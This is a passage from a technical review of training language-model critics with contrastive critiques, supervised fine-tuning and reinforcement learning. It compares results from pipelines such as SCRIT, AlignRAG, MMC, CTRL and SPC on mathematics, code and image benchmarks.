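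The filtering may also have contributed to the gap. All three sets of critiques covered the same problems and solutions, but it is unclear from the test's description whether they all passed the same self-check. Without that check, the contrastive critic's location score at 10,000 examples was 37.2, slightly below the level direct critiques eventually reached.

The most informative baseline for SCRIT would be direct critiques checked against the answer key. SCRIT's self-check doesn't use the key, so a direct critique that approves a wrong solution can pass if the model judges the solution correct again. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) trains reasoning models on their own critiques after a check against the known answer, with no reference solution. Comparing that method with SCRIT on the same problems would show whether reading a correct solution helps the annotator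 more than knowing the right answer alone.

### AlignRAG with and without the comparison

Wei and colleagues tested actors without a critic, with an untrained critic, and with critics trained on direct or contrastive critiques. All the critics were versions of LLaMA3.1-8B. The table shows accuracy averaged over seven question-answering datasets.

| Actor | No critic | Untrained critic | Direct critiques | Contrastive critiques |
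|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.6 | 47.3 | 49.6 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 47.4 | 49.5 | 51.4 | 53.6 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 44.5 | 45.2 | 47.6 | 51.1 |

On average, an untrained critic added 1.8 points, training on direct critiques added another 2.2, and training by comparison added 3.0 more. The critics rank in the same order for all three actors.

However, comparison helped much more on HotpotQA and SQuAD, where the gain averaged 6.0 points, than on the other five datasets, where it averaged 1.9. The training questions came from those five, so Wei and colleagues see the larger gains as a sign that the critic generalises to unfamiliar questions.

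Another explanation is that the critic learned to write answers the actor can copy, because its training targets also contain the better response. InstructRAG, which uses no critic and trains the actor to explain how the documents lead to the right answer, shows roughly how much training on answers can achieve. Average scores across HotpotQA and SQuAD ranged, depending on the actor, from 11.6 to 18.0 per cent for untrained actors without a critic, from 24.9 to 28.4 per cent for InstructRAG, and from 27.5 to 30.7 per cent for actors with AlignRAG's critic. Learning to write good answers could therefore account for much of the critic's benefit on these datasets. Training another critic without the better response in its targets would show whether it does.

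Wei and colleagues also report that an 8-billion-parameter critic trained on contrastive critiques can beat the 72-billion-parameter model that wrote them. The larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, had not been trained as a critic.

| Actor | Untrained 72B critic | 8B critic, direct critiques from the 72B model | 8B critic, contrastive critiques from the 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.1 | 49.3 | 52.4 |
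| Qwen2.5-14B | 51.3 | 51.5 | 53.8 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 49.6 | 47.7 | 51.5 |

The smaller critic leads by 2.2 points on average, but again almost all of the lead comes from HotpotQA and SQuAD, where it is about seven points ahead. On the other five datasets, the two critics are within 0.3 points of each other on average. Matching a much larger model there is still a good result for a small critic, which costs far less to run. But the larger critic had no training on this task, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of specialised training than of how large a critic needs to be.

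### SCRIT's results on different kinds of solutions

With all 170,000 examples, SCRIT improved its starting model on every kind of solution that Tang and colleagues tested, but the gains varied widely. The table includes OpenAI's o1-mini for comparison.

| Test | Untrained model | SCRIT | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting wrong solutions | 39.7 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Correcting a balanced set | 57.7 | 62.1 | 65.7 |
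| Correcting the untrained model's own solutions | 61.7 | 62.9 | 65.8 |
| Locating errors | 37.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 |

The 10.3-point gain on wrong solutions is a poor guide to everyday use, because that test has no correct solutions for a suspicious critic to reject by mistake. The gain was only 1.2 points on the model's own solutions, which are a more realistic test. A critic that approved all of them would have scored roughly 64, so even after training, the critic probably made slightly more correct answers wrong than it fixed.

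Much of the improvement also comes from one dataset, MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions on science and mathematics. On the balanced set, the MMLU-STEM score rose from 42.1 to 64.7, while scores on the other seven datasets rose by an average of 1.8 points and fell on three of them. The untrained model would have scored about 50 on MMLU-STEM by changing nothing, so training may mainly have stopped it from changing right answers to wrong ones. For the model's own solutions, the average gain without MMLU-STEM is only 0.2 points. But on wrong solutions, scores rose by at least five points on every dataset.

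Scores for locating errors rose by 7 to 11 points on the four parts of ProcessBench but by only 0.9 on PRM800K, the other set of human-labelled solutions. The paper doesn't explain this difference. Training on mathematics also helped in science, where the score on balanced solutions rose from 52.8 to 61.4. A separate critic trained on 10,000 critiques of scientific reasoning reached 67.4, so scientific examples helped more than a larger number of mathematical ones.

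### MMC's results with different actors

Liu and colleagues tested their MMC critic with three actors on seven benchmarks of questions about images. With Qwen2-VL-7B on MathVista, an untrained critic added only 0.7 points of accuracy. This table shows how many points the complete critic added.

| Benchmark | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
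| ScienceQA | 11.6 | 10.5 | 4.9 |
| ChartQA | 2.9 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| MathVista | 9.9 | 5.4 | 9.0 |
| MathVision | 6.1 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| MathVerse | 7.1 | 0.4 | 4.9 |
| M³CoT | 15.9 | 8.6 | 13.0 |

InternVL2-8B had no part in producing the training data, so the critic was doing more than repeating criticisms that suited the actors it had learned from. But the critic had trained on questions from the M³CoT training set, and the actors had no comparable training. The gains were largest on M³CoT, so some of the benefit may come from the critic's practice with that kind of question. However, the data also included ChartQA's training questions, and the gains on ChartQA were small. To separate the effect of practice from the effect of criticism, Liu and colleagues could have trained an actor on correct solutions to the same questions and tested it without a critic.

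Most of the gain on MathVista came from the first revision.

| Revision | Accuracy afterwards | Solutions that the critic sent back |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | – |
| First | 66.0 | 335 |
| Second | 67.5 | 170 |
| Third | 67.9 | 137 |
| Fourth | 68.1 | 115 |

If the test had 1,000 questions, the 335 revisions in the first round produced a net gain of 78 right answers, and the 115 in the fourth produced a net gain of two. By the fourth round, the critic was accepting at least 206 of the 321 wrong answers, up from at least 83 in the first, and further rounds couldn't correct the ones it accepted.

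### SCORE and the choice of what to revise

The gains from SCORE, a 2024 pipeline that predates the others, depended heavily on the verifier. When Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 as the verifier, average accuracy over five datasets rose by 4.3 points for LLaMA-2-13B and 8.3 for Gemma-7B. With the small trained verifiers, both models gained less than half a point on GSM8K, and neither improved on a set of easier MATH problems.

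The small verifiers missed most of the errors. About 63 per cent of the GSM8K solutions were wrong, but LLaMA's verifier sent back only 19 per cent of all solutions and Gemma's 28 per cent.

A verifier that finds more errors can still lower accuracy if it also rejects correct solutions. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues started with a LLaMA model fine-tuned on correct solutions, which scored 42.7 per cent on GSM8K. GPT-3.5 detected errors better than the small verifier (an F1 score of 59.7 against 47.3), but accuracy fell to 31.5 per cent when GPT-3.5 chose which solutions to revise. With the small verifier, accuracy was 42.8 per cent. GPT-3.5 presumably sent back many correct answers, which the model then changed to wrong ones.

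An oracle verifier removes this problem and makes the effect of training clearer. When the verifier sent back only wrong GSM8K solutions, LLaMA fixed 4.0 per cent of them before training on contrastive critiques and 14.0 per cent afterwards, while Gemma's share rose from 2.1 to 17.4 per cent. Both models still failed to fix more than four in five.

On multiple-choice questions, the oracle itself helps a lot because it rules out one option. On QASC, a set of science questions, the untrained LLaMA model gained 10.2 points with an oracle and the trained one gained 12.1, so most of the trained model's gain did not come from training on critiques.

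### More attempts and better actors

A revision is another attempt at the problem, so researchers need to compare revising with sampling more solutions. Zhang and colleagues did this by sampling ten solutions per question and choosing the final answer by a vote weighted by the small verifier's confidence in each solution. They then added critiques and revisions for the solutions that the verifier doubted.

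| Model and test | One solution | Ten solutions with voting | Ten solutions with voting and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B, GSM8K | 37.2 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, MATH subset | 23.8 | 30.9 | 29.8 |
| Gemma-7B, GSM8K | 36.3 | 39.5 | 41.1 |
| Gemma-7B, MATH subset | 27.1 | 34.3 | 35.9 |

Voting provided most of the improvement in every row. For LLaMA on GSM8K, ten solutions and a weak verifier did better than the 41.4 per cent reached by one revision guided by GPT-4. Revision added about 1.7 points in three of the four cases and lowered accuracy in the fourth, and it used extra computing that could have generated more samples. MMC's critic sends a solution back up to four times, but the MMC results include no comparison with a vote among five solutions.

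More recent comparisons have produced conflicting results on whether revision is worth the computing it uses. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) describes a system that revises several answers until they stop changing, then uses the remaining computing for new attempts. Revising the initial answers added at most 2.5 points, while the new attempts added 3.0 to 6.0. SETS, an alternative with an explicit critique step, scored 1.5 points lower on MATH500 and about the same on the other benchmarks. In contrast, *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that critique and revision beat parallel answers, even from a well-trained actor. However, that critic learned through reinforcement learning, and neither comparison tests a critic that learned only from contrastive critiques.

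Gains from revision also depend on how well the actor uses criticism. Yang and colleagues saw this in meeting planning, and the contrast was even greater in speeding up computer programs, where changing the critic's size made a difference of 4 points and changing the reviser's size made a difference of 50. The larger critics could still be better. In one example, the smallest critic noticed that a planned meeting was too short, and the largest also noticed that another meeting had an impossible time. But if final accuracy hardly changes with such differences, it is a weak measure of critique quality.

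*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in creative writing, where no answer key exists. The researchers first replaced a small critic with a larger one, keeping the draft and the actor fixed. A model judge rated the larger critic's feedback more highly, but the actor didn't reliably follow it more closely, and the revised text improved little more than before. They then gave the same critiques to larger actors, which followed them more closely and improved more. These results rely on model judges, which have their own weaknesses, but they suggest that better critiques don't automatically lead to better revisions.

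Training the actor can also change the result greatly. *ReCrit* (2026) trains models to correct their answers to scientific questions when criticised, without abandoning right answers under pressure. This raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy after criticism from 38.15 to 51.49 per cent, compared with 39.09 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning. The gain is larger than the average gain from any critic in AlignRAG, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

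SCRIT's location score is better evidence of improved critiques than MMC's or AlignRAG's accuracy, because the critic has to identify the faulty step itself and there is no separate actor that could reach the right answer despite a poor critique. But the critic also has to correct the solution, so some of the improvement may be in its ability to solve problems.

### Stronger models and questions without an answer key

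The critics in the four pipelines start from models released in 2023 or 2024, which are much weaker than those of late 2026. A reference solution helps most when a model would otherwise approve faulty work, which stronger models do less often on school and competition problems. We might therefore expect the advantage of training by comparison to shrink on those problems but remain on harder ones, where reliable references are also harder to find.

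Within the range that Tang and colleagues tested, the benefit didn't shrink as models grew. SCRIT raised a 32-billion-parameter model's correction score by 2.6 points and its location score by 5.7, and raised a 72-billion-parameter model's scores by 5.3 and 7.3. But the larger model was not much better before training. It scored 53.0 on correction and 37.8 on location, against 53.9 and 35.8 for the smaller one, so these results are weak evidence about models that start out as strong critics.

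Nearly all of these experiments also use questions with known answers, both to choose the training pairs and to score the results. They don't show whether training by comparison helps a critic of legal arguments or research plans, where even the reference solution might be the worse of the two.

### Using the comparison to train solvers

Liu and colleagues (CRPS, 2026) tested comparison more recently, though for solvers instead of critics. They trained DeepSeekMath-7B on 30,000 new solutions written by gpt-5-mini, and it averaged 50.4 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks. Training on 590,000 correct solutions selected in more conventional ways gave 48.3 per cent with RFT and 49.4 per cent with DART-Math.

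The paper's abstract claims a 20-fold reduction in training data with 60,000 examples, but using that many would be only about a tenfold reduction. The 20-fold figure fits the 30,000-example dataset. The size of the reduction also depends on which benchmarks are averaged.

| Benchmark | CRPS, 30,000 examples | DART-Math, 590,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 56.3 | 53.6 |
| GSM8K | 84.8 | 86.8 |
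| CollegeMath | 40.1 | 40.7 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 68.5 | 61.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 23.2 | 21.7 |
| TheoremQA | 29.2 | 32.2 |

The CRPS and DART-Math models each do better on three of the six tests. Without DeepMind Mathematics, which tests arithmetic and algebra, the CRPS model would average 46.7 per cent and the DART-Math model 47.0. CRPS has a clearer advantage when the datasets are the same size, averaging 52.0 per cent to DART-Math's 47.4 with 60,000 examples each.

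The use of a stronger teacher, gpt-5-mini, to write the new solutions doesn't explain that advantage by itself. When gpt-5-mini rewrote correct solutions without seeing any wrong ones, the result was 47.5 per cent, no better than the 47.7 from plain correct solutions. Removing the comparison also lowered LLaMA3-8B's score by 2.5 points and Mistral-7B's by 2.2. Comparison therefore helped three different solver models, all with the same teacher.

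The smaller dataset cut training time from 192 GPU-hours to 10, but these figures don't include the search or the work done by gpt-5-mini. Liu and colleagues estimate that the savings make up for this extra work once someone has trained two models on the data.

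## Adding reinforcement learning to critique fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning rewards a critic for writing text that resembles the annotator's, whether or not the critic has found a real error. It also gives the critic no feedback on the critiques it writes itself, so a critic that tends to invent arithmetic errors, as in critique 2 of the jacket problem, gets no direct signal that those errors don't exist.

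The solutions in a fixed dataset can also go out of date. In *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models from three successive rounds of training critique one another's solutions. The third-round version of DeepSeek-Math-7B critiqued second-round solutions with 27.8 per cent accuracy and third-round solutions with 20.1 per cent. They conclude that training on old solutions prepares a critic poorly for current mistakes. However, the critics from all three rounds did worst on third-round solutions, so those solutions may have been harder to critique.

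In reinforcement learning, the critic writes its own critiques and learns from their results.

### How the training works

Most of the systems below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which repeats these steps:

1. Give the critic a problem and a solution, and sample several critiques.
2. Give each critique a reward R. For example, have the actor revise the solution and set R to 1 if the revision is right and 0 if it is wrong.
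3. Compute each critique's *advantage*, A = (R − mean) / standard deviation, where both statistics come from the same group of critiques.
4. Raise the probability of the word-pieces in critiques with a positive advantage and lower it for those with a negative one. A penalty usually keeps the critic close to its starting point.

Suppose the critic writes the four critiques of trace B, and the actor reaches 100 dollars only with critiques 3 and 4. The rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1. The update makes the invented slip in critique 2 less likely, which imitation does only indirectly. But critique 3, which leaks the answer, gets the same advantage as critique 4, which explains the error.

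If all four revisions had failed, every advantage would be zero and the critic would learn nothing. Reinforcement learning therefore helps only once the critic can sometimes write a useful critique, which is one reason to begin with supervised critiques.

Reinforcement learning might also ease the missing-reference problem. A critic that can't tell which of two conflicting steps is wrong could get more reward for reporting the conflict than for guessing. But training can reinforce such critiques only if the critic sometimes writes them.

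### Rewarding critiques that lead to working code

Code suits this method because tests can check a revision automatically. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 18,820 programming problems to train a critic called CTRL. The annotator and the actor were both Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and the critic was trained from the same model.

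For the supervised stage, they ran the actor's programs and gave the annotator hints based on the results. If a program passed every test, they asked for brief praise. If it failed completely, they suggested starting again, and if it failed in part, they included the error message and the failing test in the hint. They then trained the critic on the critiques without the hints. The test results replaced the reference solution used in the other pipelines.

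In the second stage, the reward for a critique was 1 if the revised program passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of competition problems. The middle columns give percentages of all programs, and the last column gives the average of the F1 scores for recognising passing and failing programs.

| Critic | Passing after revision | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs spoiled | Verdict score |
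|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 | 61.2 |
| After supervised training | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 | 68.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 | 69.1 |

The supervised stage produced nearly all the improvement in the critic's verdicts but did not improve the final pass rate. It helped the actor fix more programs, but the actor also broke 38 per cent of the correct ones. Reinforcement learning cut that share to 11 per cent. The trained critic then did as well without test results as the untrained critic did with them.

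The benefit varied with the actor and the test. After five rounds of revision, GPT-4o's pass rate on CodeContests rose from 20.6 to 25.5 per cent. On LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, GPT-4o passed 33.4 per cent after one critique from the trained critic and 35.4 per cent after one from the untrained critic.

The trained critic also prompted larger rewrites. Revised programs had an average similarity of 0.31 to the originals, compared with 0.48 when the untrained model critiqued its own work. Xie and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the critic recommends structural changes. But the critic may also have learned that telling the actor to start again often works, even when the critic hasn't correctly diagnosed the error.

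### When a critique works for the wrong reason

Bao and colleagues argue that rewarding only the outcome can encourage false critiques, because an actor may fail after a correct critique and succeed after a wrong one. Revision filters have the same weakness, but reinforcement learning can make it worse because repeated updates push the critic towards whatever earns the reward, while a filter only lets some bad critiques through.

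Their own system, SCOP, trains one model to solve problems, critique its solutions and correct them. It starts from critiques that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote with a reference solution in view. During reinforcement learning, the model writes n corrections for each critique, and if m of them are right, the critique earns

m/n + h(c)

where h(c) is −1 if hand-written rules detect a made-up claim and 0 otherwise. The penalty is large. A made-up critique that always led to the right answer would earn 0, the same as an honest critique that never did.

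The penalty depends on what the rules can detect. A rule could detect a quotation that doesn't appear in the trace, but would be unlikely to detect a mistaken explanation of what 20 per cent refers to. Reinforcement learning raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 60.2 to 68.8 per cent for DeepSeek-Math-7B and from 72.3 to 78.4 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. These gains don't show that the critiques became more truthful, because the training also rewarded the model for solving problems.

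Another reply is to reward the critic for finding the faulty step. The critic would not be rewarded for critique 3, which names no step. But it would be rewarded for critique 5, a new critique of trace B that names the right step and gives a false reason: "Step 3 has an arithmetic slip: 80 + 16 is 98."

An actor that followed critique 5 would get 98, so only critique 4 both identifies the right step and leads to a correct revision. But a critique that said "Step 3 has an arithmetic slip. The original price was 100 dollars" would earn both rewards even though its explanation is false. Combining the rewards makes critiques with wrong reasons less likely to be rewarded, but doesn't rule them out.

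### Training against a model that plants errors

Rewarding the right step requires labels, which are expensive when people provide them. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) produces them with a game between two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One copy, the "sneaky generator", rewrites a correct step so that it contains an error. The other, the critic, reads the problem, the earlier steps and the altered step, then writes a short critique with a verdict. The critic receives +1 and the generator −1 if the critic catches the error, and the rewards are reversed if it doesn't.

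To check that the generator's change hurts the solution, another model tries to finish it from both the original and the altered step. The pair qualifies only if at least 75 per cent of attempts succeed from the original step and none succeed from the altered one. A true but misleading step could still pass this test. However, the generator loses when the critic spots an error, which discourages the simple, repetitive mistakes that made inserted errors poor training data in SCRIT.

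Before the game, Chen and colleagues trained the critic with supervised learning on about 21,800 critiques of human-labelled steps. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B generated the critiques, GPT-4 shortened them, and the researchers kept those whose verdicts matched the labels. They tested the critic on individual steps from ProcessBench, half of them wrong. Its average recall over correct and wrong steps was 62.8 per cent before training, 70.8 after supervised training and 77.7 after two rounds of reinforcement learning in the game. The model that generated the original critiques scored 75.2, so the critic surpassed it only after reinforcement learning.

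Training helped only when the generator was strong enough relative to the critic it played. In one version of the second round, the generator fooled the updated critic only 13.2 per cent of the time, and training on those games lowered the critic's score from 76.8 to 72.0. Training on games against the original critic, which the generator fooled 32.5 per cent of the time, produced the final score of 77.7.

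*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao et al., 2026) also rewards verdicts on individual steps, but uses human labels. Its model analyses each step in writing under four headings: whether it fits the earlier steps, whether later steps use it reasonably, whether it helps solve the problem and whether it is valid in itself. For the supervised stage, Qwen3-235B-Instruct inserted errors into correct solutions and wrote the analyses. The reinforcement stage used harder cases, on which the supervised model had given at least one wrong verdict.

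Adding reinforcement learning raised the 4-billion-parameter version's average F1 on ProcessBench from 72.3 to 74.3. It made no difference on school mathematics (GSM8K), but the score on Omni-MATH rose from 70.5 to 75.1. Much of that rise came from the critic accepting more of the correct solutions, 80.9 per cent instead of 74.0.

Both systems reward the verdict and leave the explanation unchecked, so critique 5 would earn as much as critique 4 for rejecting step 3.

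### Penalties for rejecting sound work

A critic rewarded only for finding errors would learn to flag correct steps too, so Chen and colleagues also include correct steps in the game. Even so, on steps from PRM800K, the first round of training raised the share of errors that the critic caught from 74.2 to 86.1 per cent but lowered the share of correct steps that it accepted from 67.8 to 59.4 per cent. After the second round, the critic caught 76.9 per cent of errors and accepted 74.8 per cent of correct steps.

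*ReCrit* applies an explicit penalty to the model that responds to criticism. The reward is 1 for correcting a wrong answer, −1 for abandoning a right one, 0.6 for keeping a right one and −0.1 for staying wrong.

Suppose a model starts with 50 right answers out of 100. Under *ReCrit*'s weights, it gets a total reward of 25 if it never changes an answer. If it corrects ten answers and spoils ten, it still ends with 50 right, but its total reward is only 20. A reward based only on final answers would be the same in both cases. Under *ReCrit*, a model has to correct about three answers for every two it spoils to match the reward for changing nothing.

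*Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite fault, rubber-stamping, after supervised training. Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve problems and critique each step as it went. For the supervised stage, they used critiques written by GPT-5, keeping 5,056 examples in which GPT-5 judged the final answer correctly. The reinforcement stage rewarded correct answers and, in the full version, correct verdicts on the model's own final answers.

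| Training | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Sound steps accepted | Faulty steps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 98.8 | 11.4 | 94.3 | 31.1 |
| Plus reward for solving | 95.7 | 21.2 | 93.9 | 31.6 |
| Plus reward for verdicts | 89.8 | 42.6 | 85.1 | 57.3 |

The supervised critic approved nearly everything, even though the critiques it was trained on had correct final verdicts. Rewarding correct verdicts helped much more than training to solve problems better, which helped only a little. Step-level critiques also improved, although the reward checked only the verdict on the final answer. GPT-5-mini labelled the steps, and its labels agreed with those of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on about 88 per cent of steps in one dataset.

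The final critic still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Its reward would also do little to make it object to trace D, which confuses 20 per cent with 20 dollars but still reaches the right price, 100. The critic is rewarded for accepting that answer, whatever it writes about step 2.

### Can the critic do without written critiques?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, had about 40,000 pairs of answers to questions about images, each with a label for the better answer and an explanation by GPT. They discarded the explanations because they worried that a critic trained on them would reproduce GPT's judgements, and they wanted it to work out its own way of comparing answers. The critic writes its reasoning before it chooses. 90 per cent of its reward depends on choosing the labelled answer, and the rest depends on the format.

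The table shows how well critics built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged answers on two benchmarks. For supervised training, it gives the version with the best average.

| Training | VLRewardBench | MM-RLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7 | 71.8 | 61.3 |
| Supervised, with explanations | 52.5 | 72.5 | 62.5 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement | 57.9 | 77.0 | 67.5 |
| Reinforcement only | 61.5 | 74.7 | 68.1 |

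Explanations added little by themselves, and starting with them gave no clear advantage. Which combination is better depends on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues suggest that supervised training followed by reinforcement learning has some advantages when judging is the only goal, but they favour skipping the explanations for a model that must also answer questions well.

Dropping the explanations is most justified for preferences, where the annotator often has to invent reasons for someone else's choice. But reinforcement learning on the choice alone doesn't make the critic's own reasons true either. Choosing between two answers is also easier than criticising one, and the untrained model could already choose correctly fairly often.

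Zhang and colleagues report that GPRM's reinforcement learning failed to converge without a supervised stage, because the model had to learn its four-part analysis and the output format at the same time. The two findings are compatible if supervised critiques matter most when the starting model rarely produces anything that receives a reward.

### Using a critique to correct a solver word by word

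In ordinary GRPO, every word-piece in a wrong solution gets the same advantage, so the sound opening of trace B counts against the actor as much as the faulty third step. *Self-distillation* tries to give more precise feedback. A model, the *student*, solves a problem. The same model then acts as the *teacher*, reading the reference solution and scoring the student's text without writing anything. For word-piece yₜ, the signal is

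Δₜ = log P(yₜ | problem, reference, earlier text) − log P(yₜ | problem, earlier text)

If the teacher recognised an error, Δₜ should be clearly negative there, and training could lower the probability of those words.

*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* tests whether this happens. A model marked the errors in wrong solutions, and the researchers used only those that both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 accepted. Because any solution in the prompt can change the teacher's predictions, they subtracted the effect of an unrelated reference of similar length. The reference hardly changed the teacher's predictions at the first error. Even averaged over whole solutions, the signal did not reliably separate right solutions from wrong ones to the same problem, and a larger teacher didn't help.

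The researchers explain this by treating error-finding as a search, which involves comparing the two solutions and following their differences until one turns out to matter. A scoring teacher only predicts the next word of a fixed text, so it cannot write out that comparison. Writing a critique does the search first, and the teacher can then score the solution with the result in its prompt.

On logic puzzles, the teacher's top prediction became a word such as "Wait" or "But" at 23.9 per cent of the positions examined after errors when the prompt included GPT-5.2's critiques, compared with 4.9 per cent when it included only the reference. Self-written critiques also became more useful as model size increased. An exception to the general pattern occurred when Olmo-3-32B-Think scored its own solutions to logic puzzles. The reference lowered its scores for the faulty text almost as much as GPT-5.2's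 critiques did (0.41 against 0.43 standard deviations), while its own critiques had almost no effect.

The training results are also less one-sided than the paper's title suggests. In the logic puzzle run described earlier, the researchers trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct using reference-based scoring, both with and without critiques. They also trained it without that scoring.

| Training | Accuracy on larger puzzles |
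|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.9 |
| GRPO with critiques by gpt-5-mini | 56.4 |
| GRPO with reference-based scoring | 56.7 |
| GRPO with both | 60.6 |

Scoring with the reference helped as much as the critiques did, even though its signal at errors is weak. The student must therefore learn something from it that the location tests don't measure. Combining the two methods gives nearly the sum of their separate gains, so the student seems to learn different things from each.

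Critiques may be most valuable when every attempt fails and GRPO provides no training signal. In a pilot, the researchers chose four puzzles that Olmo-3-7B-Think had failed 64 times each. With ordinary GRPO, the model solved one by chance. When critiques provided the missing advantage, it solved two of the other three, but the researchers ran each method only once.

The researchers also inserted critiques into wrong solutions by Olmo-3-32B-Think and let the model continue from the first sentence that the critique flagged. On 19 problems that it had failed eight times, 9.3 per cent of the new attempts succeeded, compared with 4.3 per cent when it restarted from a fixed point with only an instruction to correct its reasoning. The two setups differed in both the restart point and the critique, so the comparison can't show which one helped.

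Generating critiques adds a modest amount of computing. It took 6 per cent of the time for each training step when the model wrote its own critiques, and about a fifth when gpt-5-mini wrote them. But every critique came from a model that had the reference solution, so these experiments don't show what a critic could achieve without one.
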